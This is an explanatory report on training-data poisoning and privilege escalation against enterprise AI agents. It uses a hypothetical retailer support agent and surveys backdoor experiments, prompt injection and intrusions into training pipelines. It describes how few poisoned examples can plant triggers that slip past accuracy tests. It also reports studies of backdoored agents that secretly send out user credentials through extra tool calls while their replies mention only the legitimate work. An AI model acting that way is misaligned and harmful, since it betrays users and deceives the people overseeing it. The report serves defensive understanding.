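# Training-data manipulation and privilege escalation against enterprise AI systems

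## How an enterprise AI system is built and where attackers can reach it

An enterprise AI system is software that a company builds around a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue the text it is given. Companies use these systems to answer customers, search their own documents and, increasingly, do work in other software, such as issuing refunds or updating records. Attackers can turn such a system against its owner in two broad ways. In data poisoning, they add or alter training data so that the model learns what they want it to. In privilege escalation, they leave the model unchanged and use the chat window, or the documents the system reads, to reach data and actions they have no right to.

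How far either attack gets depends on who can write to each part of the system, and one company seldom owns all the parts. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) notes in its classification of attacks on machine learning that different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build the application on top. A company at the end of that chain inherits any problems introduced earlier.

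### A retailer's support agent

An online retailer might have an AI support agent that customers use through a chat window and support staff use from their own screens. The agent runs on a supplier's model, which the retailer retrains every month on closed support tickets. It reads a library of policy documents, looks up orders, issues refunds of up to £200, and can change payout accounts, the bank accounts that receive customers' refunds. Company policy lets only staff order a change of payout account, after an identity check. But the agent has its own login to the order and payment systems, which lets it make the change no matter who is typing.

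People can write to this system at six points, most of them without breaking into anything.

| Part of the system | Who can write to it in the ordinary course of work | Whose permissions apply |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Anyone whose web pages the supplier collects; the supplier's staff | The supplier's |
| Fine-tuning data | Customers and support staff, through their tickets; the engineers who prepare the dataset | Those of the training pipeline's account, which reads tickets and saves new models |
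| System prompt | The retailer's developers | The developers' |
| Policy library | Policy editors, and whoever writes the documents they import | The agent's, which can read the whole library |
| Conversation | The customer or staff member who is typing | That person's, if the software checks them |
| Tools | Developers, and the vendors whose tools they install | Those of the agent's own account |

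### From pretraining to tool calls

In pretraining, the supplier trains the model to predict the next fragment of text in a collection that comes largely from the open internet. Each error leads to small changes in the model's parameters, the numbers that hold what it has learned. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion such fragments. In most cases no single organisation controls all of that text. A dataset is often a list of links to other people's servers, and an attacker who buys one of the listed domains can replace the page behind the link. After pretraining, the supplier trains the model further on answers that people wrote and on people's comparisons of its replies, to make it helpful and to curb harmful output.

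The retailer sees none of this work and can only decide whether to trust it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) examines whether a small amount of poisoned text in pretraining alone can survive all later training and still steer an agent. Research cited by NIST gives reason to take this risk seriously, since tampering with a pretrained model persisted through both the buyer's own training and extra safety training.

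The retailer's monthly retraining is fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset. Each closed ticket becomes an example that pairs the customer's message with the staff member's reply and actions. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that the recorded response becomes more likely when a similar message arrives. This step is part of the training pipeline, which consists of the data sources, code, machines and people that turn raw data into a deployed model. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on such pipelines, lists the usual steps in order as collecting data, cleaning it, training, evaluating, passing an approval gate, deploying and monitoring.

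Agents learn much of their skill with tools from task-specific examples, according to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), so a poisoned example can change what an agent does as well as what it says. The same survey describes poisoned records that arrive through routine data collection, without the attacker accessing the dataset directly. At the retailer, for example, text from every customer's ticket goes into the next month's training data.

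Once the model is running, the developers steer it with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software puts before each user's message. It might include the refund limit and the rule about payout accounts. The policy library is a retrieval store. When a customer asks about a return, the software searches it for matching passages and passes them to the model with the question. Developers like this arrangement because they can change what the system knows by editing a document, without retraining the model, but anyone else who can edit a document can do the same.

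The model receives the system prompt, the retrieved passages and the customer's message as a single sequence of text, with no separate channels for data and instructions. NIST traces many of the weaknesses of these applications to this lack of separation. A similar flaw has let attackers insert commands into database queries for decades. A refund limit that exists only in the system prompt therefore guides the model but does not restrict the account that pays the refund.

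An agent is a model that can call tools in a loop. The model produces a tool call, which is a request to run one named tool with particular values, such as the refund tool with an order number and an amount. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces either another call or a final answer. Tool results can also bring outside text into the model's input. For example, an order record may contain a delivery note that a customer wrote.

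Some products give the agent no authority of its own. Salesforce's *Get Started with Agentforce for Employees* describes an agent that logs in as the employee it is helping and follows that person's permissions. A customer has no login on the retailer's payment system, so the support agent runs under a dedicated account. The agent can then see or do anything that account can, for anyone who talks to it, unless some other check prevents it.

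Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber agencies from five countries wrote together, states that the level of risk follows directly from the privileges an agent holds. One of its examples of excessive privilege is a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to older software, whose developers could list its actions in advance. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) from NIST's cybersecurity centre, still treats it as an open question how to set least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict the actions it will need. The draft also leaves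 this question open for agents that act on someone's behalf.

### Planting false tickets

In the simplest form of data poisoning, a fraudster might get false tickets into the retailer's system that show a certain kind of complaint always ending in a refund without proof of return. At the end of the month, the pipeline collects them with all the other tickets, and the next model learns the pattern.

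A more careful attacker would aim for a backdoor, behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. The model would treat ordinary customers correctly and pay out only when a message contained, for example, a certain phrase. If the trigger is a rare string, the attacker has to place it where the agent will read it, because it never turns up by chance. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* treats strings that occur in ordinary text as more dangerous because the attacker doesn't have to deliver them to the agent.

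A customer writes only the request in a ticket, and a staff member writes the response. To control both, an attacker needs a careless employee, a staff login or access to the dataset itself. NIST notes more generally that poisoning is difficult to carry out in the real world because it requires some control over training.

The documented cases that NIST lists are still close to the retailer's situation, because in each one the operator kept updating a model with data from outsiders. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and took it down in less than 24 hours, after users poisoned it through conversation. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. On VirusTotal, a service that classifies malware, someone submitted many near-identical samples of one ransomware family, and the service began to misclassify that family. These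 systems were older and simpler than a modern agent, and none could issue a refund, but they show that people exploit models that learn from their users.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that writers apply the word "poisoning" to pretraining data, fine-tuning data, retrieval stores, tool descriptions and an agent's memory, and that the consequences differ. A false page in the policy library misleads the agent only while it stays there, but a false ticket used in training changes the model's parameters, and deleting the ticket afterwards does not undo the change.

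### Borrowing the agent's permissions

*Testing for Privilege escalation (OTG-AUTHZ-003)*, a guide from the web-security foundation OWASP, defines privilege escalation as a user gaining access to more resources or functions than they are normally allowed, when the application should have prevented it. The guide separates vertical from horizontal escalation. In vertical escalation, a user reaches what belongs to a more privileged account. At the retailer, a customer does this by getting the agent to change a payout account, which only staff may do. In horizontal escalation, a user reaches what belongs to a similar account, as when a customer has the agent read out a stranger's address and order history. This requires no staff role, because every customer may look up their own orders. A customer who gets the agent to redirect a stranger's refunds to the customer's own bank account has escalated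 both vertically and horizontally.

The customer has no right to change payout accounts, but the agent does and makes the change for them, so the customer never has to break into the payment system. Security engineers call a program with high privileges a confused deputy when someone who lacks those privileges induces it to use them. The pattern is older than language models. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Android phones, where an app without permission to see the user's location gets the location through the system settings app, which has that permission.

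Attackers can make a language model follow their instructions by writing in ordinary language, a technique called prompt injection. It is direct when the attacker types the text into the conversation, and indirect when the text arrives in material the model reads, such as a document or a delivery note. The victim of indirect injection is often the person using the agent. The harm depends on the tools the model can use. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

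Sometimes an attacker can simply ask an agent to do something harmful, without tricking it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors describe a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to company devices. An insider from outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow this and nothing checks who asked. The retailer's agent has the same defect. The payment system's records would also show the fraudulent change as made by a trusted account, which makes the fraud harder to notice.

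### How each attack opens the way to the other

An enterprise would naturally give these two problems to different teams, with data scientists handling the tickets and access-control staff handling the agent. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) lends some support to that division by sorting attackers by access into outsiders, insiders, supply-chain intermediaries and end users. Data poisoners are typically outsiders who work through indirect channels, and the defences against them are perimeter and supply-chain controls. People who inject prompts are end users with legitimate logins, and the defences against them are input checks, output filters and limits on permissions.

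Monthly fine-tuning breaks down this division because it lets the same customer influence both the live agent and the training data. A customer's message is an instruction to the live agent and, once the ticket closes, a training example for the next version. Batzolis and colleagues include the same loop in their model, where adversarial input from the running application can return to the training data and carry a problem from one version to the next. They derived the model from earlier literature and did not measure attacks, so it shows that this route exists but not how often attackers use it.

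Tampering can also make a model misuse permissions it legitimately holds. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, planted a backdoor in fine-tuned agents with access to tools. When the trigger occurred in a conversation, the agent used its memory tool to fetch stored user data, then sent the data out in a request that looked like an ordinary search. At the retailer, a model with such a backdoor would have access to the order records and the refund tool from the day it went live, and an attacker would not need to persuade it to misuse them. Checking only whether the agent's account may read orders would not block any of the malicious reads.

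Privilege escalation can also enable data manipulation, by giving an attacker write access to the data that shapes the model. *Towards Secure MLOps* reports work by IBM's X-Force security team on three widely used machine-learning platforms, Azure Machine Learning, BigML and Google Cloud Vertex AI. An intruder with valid credentials for these platforms could poison training data and steal data and models. At the retailer, an intruder with such access could write both halves of a ticket, which an ordinary customer cannot do.

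IBM's researchers started from working credentials, so their result covers only the later part of that route. Whether a customer could get that far from a chat window depends on what the agent's account can access. If it can edit closed tickets, the customer needs no credentials for the training platform, because the pipeline will collect the altered tickets automatically. The retailer can reverse a payout change within the day, but a model trained on altered tickets stays in service until someone notices and trains a clean replacement.

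## How a small amount of poisoned data changes a model

A few hundred false documents among millions of honest ones may be enough to harm a model, depending on the attacker's goal. Making a model worse at everything takes a lot of poisoned data, and the damage shows up in ordinary tests. A backdoor may need very little, and ordinary tests usually miss it. An attacker can also teach a model a false claim, which has no trigger and affects anyone who asks about that subject.

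### Lower quality and false claims

Researchers often measure a language model's general quality by its perplexity, which is how poorly it predicts a text it has not seen before. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, or token. If it gives the N tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in 20 has a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing blindly among 20 options.

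In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained pairs of models that differed only in whether some of the training data was corrupt, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share of the training data, and C and a are constants that depend on the model and how long it has trained. This kind of damage therefore depends on the percentage of poisoned data, so if a developer trains on ten times as much clean data, an attacker needs about ten times as much poison to keep ε the same.

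Halder and colleagues also prove that in a mathematically smooth model the exponent a would normally be 2, so halving the poisoned share would cut the damage to a quarter. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers and changed with model size, which makes it hard to predict the damage to one model from tests on another.

The main experiment on false claims is by Alber and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, and appeared in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They put AI-written medical misinformation into The Pile, a widely used collection of training text. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that at the smallest dose, replacing 1 million of 100 billion tokens (0.001%) with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. TechSpot reports that at this dose more than 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information. At higher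 doses, the models also produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the articles had not targeted.

The poisoned models did as well as before on standard benchmarks, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses. A filter that compares a model's answers with a database of established medical facts was more successful at detecting the poisoning. It caught about 92% of the harmful answers, and about 81% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Such a filter can work because the false claim has to appear in answers to ordinary questions, but it needs a reliable record of what is true.

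Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles. That is 20 times as many articles for 20 times as much data, so they assumed that success depends on the percentage of poisoned articles rather than their number. This may well be right for attacks that teach false claims, since a larger dataset also contains more accurate articles about vaccines, which counteract the poisoned ones.

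### Why a model learns a rare trigger so easily

If a backdoor's trigger is rare enough, it appears only in the poisoned documents, so no clean documents counteract what the model learns about it.

Poisoned examples also reinforce each other because they share one trigger and one response. Ordinary examples vary more, so the changes they make to the model's parameters partly cancel out. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), which tracks training under eight backdoor attacks, gives this difference as the reason models learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones.

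Linear models, which multiply each feature of the input by a weight and add up the results, are simple enough to analyse exactly. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove that a single poisoned example can plant a backdoor in such a model. They also prove that if the clean data never varies in the direction that the poisoned example uses, the poisoned model and a clean one give identical outputs on all normal inputs. However, the larger the dataset, the more extreme the poisoned example must be, and they did not study whether a filter would notice it. Extreme numbers also have no obvious equivalent in text such as a support ticket.

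Unlike linear models, modern networks learn their own features. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyzes the effect of this difference using a network with a single artificial neuron. The attacker poisons a share π of the data with a trigger of strength α, which measures how far the trigger shifts the input. In a linear model, the strength needed for a given success rate scales as π^(−1/2), so an attacker who poisons 100 times fewer examples needs a trigger ten times as strong. A neuron that learns its own feature turns that feature into a detector for the trigger. The required strength then scales only as π^(−1/4), so the same attacker needs a trigger about three times as strong.

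In both cases, accuracy on clean inputs changes only in proportion to π², so poisoning 0.1% of the data changes it by on the order of one in a million. A single neuron is much simpler than a language model, but the result is consistent with experiments on large language models.

The same reasoning explains why accuracy tests miss backdoors. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026) gives a bound for models that classify molecules, which also applies to text. If a backdoored model behaves exactly like a clean one unless the trigger is present, its extra error on a clean test cannot exceed the chance that a test item contains the trigger and has a correct answer other than the one the backdoor produces.

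At the online retailer, a trigger phrase might appear by chance in one of every 100,000 tickets. The backdoor could then lower measured accuracy by at most 0.001 percentage points. If the retailer tested each new model on 5,000 tickets, about 19 out of 20 tests would not contain the phrase.

### The 250-document experiment

Earlier research on poisoned pretraining usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Since larger models train on more data, this implied that they were harder to attack. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested this assumption in what was then the largest experiment of its kind.

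The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making good use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which made eight set-ups. In each set-up they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data, and they ran every combination three times with different random seeds, producing 72 models.

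The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. To test this, the researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Gibberish is very hard to predict, so high perplexity after the trigger meant that the attack worked. A rise of more than 50 meant that the text was noticeably garbled.

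The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The largest models learned the backdoor about as well as the smallest, although they had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. That was about 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model, and 0.0035% of the 12 billion used to train the smallest model. If an attacker had to poison 0.1% of the larger dataset, they would need about 155,000 documents of that length.

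An attacker might have to publish more poisoned documents than the number that reach the training run. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) finds that text planted in public discussion pages can get into training data, but that how much of it survives the developer's filtering has to be estimated.

Souly and colleagues then tried a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its training on data that was between 0.1% and 5% poisoned. At every percentage, the backdoor's success rate was similar after the same number of poisoned examples. The model needed more poisoned examples when many were packed into a single training step, perhaps because it has to learn the behaviour over a certain number of separate steps.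 In a related run, the poisoned model scored within one percentage point of the clean one on all eight benchmarks.

Fine-tuning gave much the same result. The researchers planted a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, so that the trigger switched off a safety behaviour. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. In a formula the researchers fitted to the results, this number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so it hardly increases. They warn that other formulas might fit as well.

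The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. At every dataset size, the language-switching backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed an 80% success rate. The learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the parameters, mattered more than the amount of clean data. Raising it 16-fold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

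On a benchmark of 100 school-level science questions, one of the poisoned Llama models got 75% right, while its counterpart fine-tuned on clean data got 50% and the original model got 95%. A company choosing between the two fine-tuned models by these scores would have picked the one with the backdoor. Souly and colleagues suspect that the poisoned model did better because its training data was more varied.

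### What later training does to a backdoor

Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues kept training their poisoned Pythia models on clean text, the backdoor faded slowly and unevenly, at a speed that depended on how they had spread the poisoned examples through the earlier training. In one version, the backdoor weakened faster than in another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. They compared only three versions and do not claim to know the reason. In fine-tuning, when all the poisoned examples came at the start, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero.

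Training that targeted the behaviour directly worked much faster. The researchers trained the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo models on German questions with English answers, and about 100 of these examples cut the success rate to below 30%. But the researchers knew what the backdoor did, and a company that doesn't know what an attacker planted cannot write examples to counter it.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports less encouraging results for triggers that make a command-line agent run a harmful command. Poisoned data made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, and all later training data was clean. The test counted a prompt as a success if the attack worked in at least one of 32 attempts. In the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters, a trigger that occurs in ordinary text succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on people's preferences, and 92.7%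 after a last stage in which the model practised command-line tasks and was rewarded for correct results. For single attempts, the final rate was 50.9%.

The difference may come from what the clean training covered. Training a model to answer in English directly counteracts a backdoor that makes it answer in German. The agent's clean training taught it to use a command line well but did not correct what it had learned about the trigger. Model size may also matter. After the same clean training, the success rate was 13.1% in a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 51.9% in one with 1.7 billion.

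### Harder behaviours need more poison

Souly and colleagues left open whether more complicated behaviours need more poisoned data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats this as an important limit on their result. Their backdoor produced only gibberish, and the largest model they tested was much smaller than the leading ones. The experiment makes poisoning more plausible, but it does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

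Experiments from the autumn of 2026 support this caution. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned open models to make an extra tool call that sent out the user's credentials under a certain condition. The agent's reply to the user mentioned only the legitimate work. The study varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 training runs, and counted the backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time.

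| Study | Stage of training | Planted behaviour | Number of poisoned examples and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | Gibberish | 100 failed, 250 worked |
| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Switch from English to German | 50 to 90 gave a success rate above 80% |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Hidden extra tool call | Never installed below 750, often installed from about 1,000 |
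| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | Pretraining, then clean training | Harmful command | 250 gave 0%, 2,500 gave at most 1.4%, about 500,000 gave up to 92.7% |

In the experiments by Pallakonda and colleagues, as in the earlier work, the number of poisoned examples determined whether the backdoor took hold. It never did with fewer than 750, even when they made up almost half of the data. Their proportion of the data determined how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors fired on at most 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. Adding clean data therefore helped conceal the backdoor without preventing it.

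An older agent backdoor shows a similar pattern. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports an attempt to reproduce it with 156 clean examples and either 31 or 156 poisoned ones. Light fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of added parameters, failed to plant the backdoor in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Pallakonda and colleagues succeeded with the same method in a 4-billion-parameter model, but used far more poisoned examples. In the reproduction, training all the parameters of larger models tended to make the planted behaviour appear in response to ordinary requests too, where people are more likely to notice it.

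Even for one behaviour, the number of poisoned examples only roughly predicts the attack's success rate. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 50,000 documents with a rare trigger gave success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% in models of increasing size. Each figure came from a single run, and chance plays a large part in such results. Four of the runs by Pallakonda and colleagues used the same numbers of examples and ended with almost the same training error, but their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

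An attack's success also depends on which examples the attacker poisons. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) varied only this choice, keeping the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples fixed. The success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. Most experiments poison randomly chosen examples, so they can underestimate what a careful attacker would achieve.

There is much less evidence about preference data, which records people's comparisons of a model's replies. Souly and colleagues review earlier attacks on training with this data and report that they work. One attack poisoned the data for the reward model, a second model that learns people's preferences and scores the main model's replies during training. None of these studies measured how success changes with the mix of clean and poisoned data, so it is unclear whether the number of poisoned examples matters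 more than their percentage here too. A company that trains on its customers' thumbs-up ratings should not assume that a large number of honest ratings will protect it.

### What this means for the retailer

None of these experiments used support tickets or planted a backdoor that issues refunds. Issuing a refund is a tool call, so the 750 to 1,000 examples from Pallakonda and colleagues are probably a closer comparison than the 50 to 90 for switching language. But the support agent already issues refunds every day, and changing when an agent takes a familiar action may be easier than teaching it a new one.

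Suppose the retailer fine-tunes on 20,000 closed tickets a month and accepts a batch if fewer than 1% of its tickets look suspicious. That rule lets through up to 200 bad tickets. If the business grows to 200,000 tickets a month, the same rule lets through up to 2,000, which is more than Pallakonda and colleagues usually needed. A percentage limit therefore becomes weaker as the company grows. A limit on the number of suspicious tickets would avoid this problem, although the evidence does not establish a safe number.

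This would still be hard for an outside fraudster, because staff would have to grant the refund in hundreds of tickets that contain the trigger. For a company whose agents search documents and use tools, attacks on the running system may be the more urgent problem. For medical systems, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* considers hidden instructions in retrieved documents often more pressing than poisoned training data.

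The retailer's own accuracy test could also mislead it. If it sets aside some of each month's tickets to test the new model, the test tickets come from the same source as the training tickets. A false ticket in the test set would list an improper refund as the right answer, so the model would score a point for paying it. This matters most for false claims. If a fraud ring has filled the tickets with refunds that needed no proof of return, a model that has learned this false policy will look accurate.

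How long poison stays in the system depends on where each month's training begins. If the retailer continues from last month's model, the effects of several small batches of false tickets could build up, although clean tickets in between would weaken them by an unknown amount. If it starts again from the supplier's original model and trains on all past tickets, each new model learns from the old false tickets until someone finds and deletes them.

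## How attackers get into the training pipeline

A fraudster can get false tickets into the retailer's training data just by being a customer, but a customer controls little of what the model learns. An attacker can control much more by working as a data labeler or employee, using a stolen password, or tampering with the software or models that the retailer downloads.

| Route | Access the attacker needs | What they can change | Trace they leave |
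|---|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | A website, or the right to edit someone else's | Text that a supplier collects for pretraining | The page, if the supplier kept a copy and its address |
| Customer feedback | An ordinary customer account | The customer's half of a ticket, and ratings | The account, time and wording of each message |
| Outside labelling firm | Work as a contractor, or a login at the firm | Model answers, labels and comparisons | The firm's record of who wrote what |
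| Insider | A job with write access | Data, training code and settings | Changes and training runs under the person's own login |
| Storage, notebooks and model registries | A stolen login, or a flaw in a connected program | Whole datasets and finished models | Log entries under a legitimate account |
| Software dependencies | Control of a package or of the account that publishes it | Anything the installing machine can reach | The installed version, and unusual network traffic |
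| Downloaded models | An account on a model-sharing site | The model's parameters, and any scripts beside them | The downloaded files, and the public page until the site removes it |

### Public web pages and customer feedback

Anyone with a website can try to get content into a supplier's pretraining data. It is harder to tell whether they succeeded, because a chatbot that repeats a page may have learned it in training or found it through a web search. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who spent 20 minutes on an article ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. Everything in it was false, and leading chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours later. They almost certainly found the page by searching, since developers don't retrain leading models overnight, although Schneier presents the case as poisoned training data.

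The Ukrainian Week's *Data poisoning* (2025) describes a larger effort by Pravda, a Russian network of websites that publishes huge amounts of pro-Russian material in several languages, much of it retold from state media. In spring 2025, analysts at NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, revealed that the network was influencing popular chatbots. That much material could affect both training and web search, and a chatbot's answers alone don't show which was responsible. A supplier could find out more by asking the same questions with web search switched off.

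Customer feedback is easier to trace. If the retailer notices a run of odd refunds, it can look up the accounts behind them and remove those accounts' tickets from the next training batch. A fraudster can make this harder by spreading the tickets over many accounts, but still needs staff to write the responses.

### Labelling firms and insiders

When a customer can't write example answers or choose the better of two replies itself, workers at a labelling firm do it, and the customer trains on the results. One dishonest worker could plant the same wrong answer in many examples. The customer may receive only the finished file, while the firm keeps the records that would identify the worker.

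An intruder in the firm's systems could do the same to everyone's work at once. Mercor, a start-up that recruits experts in medicine, law and other fields to produce training data, had a serious breach in 2026. It began with a compromised software library, and the published accounts of how the intruders got in do not involve a contractor.

Employees don't need to break in either, and the best-documented insider case concerns training code. Fortune (2024) reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed it had fired an intern who allegedly "maliciously interfered" with its model training. The company then sued the former intern, a doctoral student, in a Beijing court. According to TechNode (2024), ByteDance alleges that the intern tampered with the code of an internal project in June and July 2024 out of dissatisfaction with how the company allocated resources. It asked for 8 million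 yuan ($1.1 million) in damages and a public apology.

These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, and ByteDance also said that the tampering affected only a research project. The case still shows how much an ordinary work login can allow, since by ByteDance's account a junior team member was able to interfere with training over two months. Sabotage gives colleagues something to investigate because it makes training runs go wrong, but an insider planting a backdoor would want every run to finish normally.

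### From a stolen password to the stored model

An outsider can get an employee's access by stealing their credentials. *Becoming the trainer* describes seven attacks on training infrastructure that Hawkins and his colleagues at IBM's X-Force Red have used against clients who hired them to test their defences. Hawkins presented the work at the TROOPERS conference in June 2025 (TROOPERS, *Becoming the Trainer*, 2025). The tests show that these attacks work in real companies, but Hawkins gives no success rates, and clients who pay for such tests are not a random sample.

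In one route, the testers use a phishing email to get into the corporate network, gain higher privileges and reach a data scientist's computer. There they find a login for Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's cloud service for building models. The login gives them access to a notebook, a document in which data scientists write and run training code. The notebook contains a plain-text password for MLflow, which records training runs and keeps a registry of finished models. With that password, the testers can list and copy the company's models.

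Attackers can also get in through the training code. The testers find an access token on a shared drive, use it to open the company's code repository, and edit a file that the training system automatically fetches and runs. Their code then runs on the training machine, which often holds other credentials, including some for the company's main data stores. A reviewer could stop this attack by checking changes before the system runs them, but not if the training job fetches the newest code without waiting for review.

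The last step is to replace a finished model. On Amazon's SageMaker, the tester needs read and write access to file storage but only read access to the model registry. The registry lists approved models, while the model files sit in ordinary cloud storage. A company could therefore carefully control who may register a model and still leave it replaceable by anyone who can write to that storage.

Hawkins calls this model poisoning, but the replacement file contains hidden commands, and the model's parameters need not change. Some model files use pickle, a format for saving Python objects that can run code when a program opens the file. When the company deploys the altered model, the commands give the tester control of the machine that serves it. An earlier IBM study, *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, did cover training-data poisoning.

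All of this appears in the logs if the company has turned logging on. For SageMaker, Hawkins suggests looking for one account that lists the models, inspects one, downloads it and uploads a replacement within 24 hours. Each action is normal for a data scientist, and some legitimate updates will follow the same sequence, so someone still has to ask the data scientist whether they made the flagged changes.

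### A file upload that reached the training data

An attacker may not need anyone's password to write to the training data if a program with access will do it for them. *Planting false realities in the AI training pipeline*, by the cloud-security company Mitiga, describes such a case, which Mitiga says it investigated for a customer.

The customer ran a website where people could upload documents for an AI system to summarise and analyse. The site built part of each file's storage location from the filename the user supplied, so an attacker could save a file outside the intended folder by choosing a name that pointed there. This flaw is called path traversal. The site's account also had permission to write to the storage that held training data, and the attacker used this access to overwrite the labelled dataset behind a live model.

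The website was a confused deputy, so the incident is an example of privilege escalation leading to data poisoning.

According to Mitiga, a small percentage of the records in the new file had different labels than in the original, which would shift some of the model's decisions without an obvious drop in accuracy. The file also paired a rare combination of values with one fixed answer, so that the combination would work as a trigger. When the file arrived, the company's system automatically retrained the model, and the company deployed the result. The attacker then sent inputs containing the trigger and got the planted answer.

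If Mitiga's account is accurate, the attacker completed every stage of a backdoor attack on a working business system. The account is difficult to check because Mitiga changed some details to protect its customer and does not give a date, the number of altered records or a measured success rate. It says the backdoor made harm possible, such as by forcing wrong decisions, but does not report any specific wrong decision or financial loss. Mitiga presumably inferred the attacker's aims from the altered file.

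To make a subtly altered copy of a dataset, an attacker has to know its name and layout, and probably needs the original. Mitiga mentions only permission to write, and does not explain how the attacker could read the file. It is also unclear how training started, because the summary refers to the next scheduled job, while the detailed account says the upload itself launched one. Neither problem shows that the incident did not happen, but a single account from a company that sells protection against such attacks is weak evidence for the details.

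The model also appears to have been a classifier, which sorts each input into one of a fixed set of categories. A classifier is simpler to poison than a language model that issues refunds, but the weakness in the storage would matter equally for both. The retailer would have the same flaw if customers uploaded photographs of damaged goods through a page whose account could also write to the folder of closed tickets. The storage log would show the page's account making the change, so investigators would have to match that entry with the website's records to find the person responsible. They could see what had changed only if the storage kept older versions of the file.

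### LiteLLM, Mercor and stolen credentials

Training pipelines depend on large amounts of third-party software, and a tampered package runs with the permissions of the machine that installs it. In March 2026, attackers used LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI models from different suppliers, to steal credentials from the companies that installed it.

Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* traces the LiteLLM attack to Trivy, a program that checks software for known security flaws. On 19 March the attackers changed version labels in a Trivy repository so that they pointed to a malicious release. LiteLLM's build system installed Trivy without specifying an exact version, and on 24 March it ran the malicious release. This gave the attackers the token that LiteLLM used to publish to PyPI, the main public library of Python packages.

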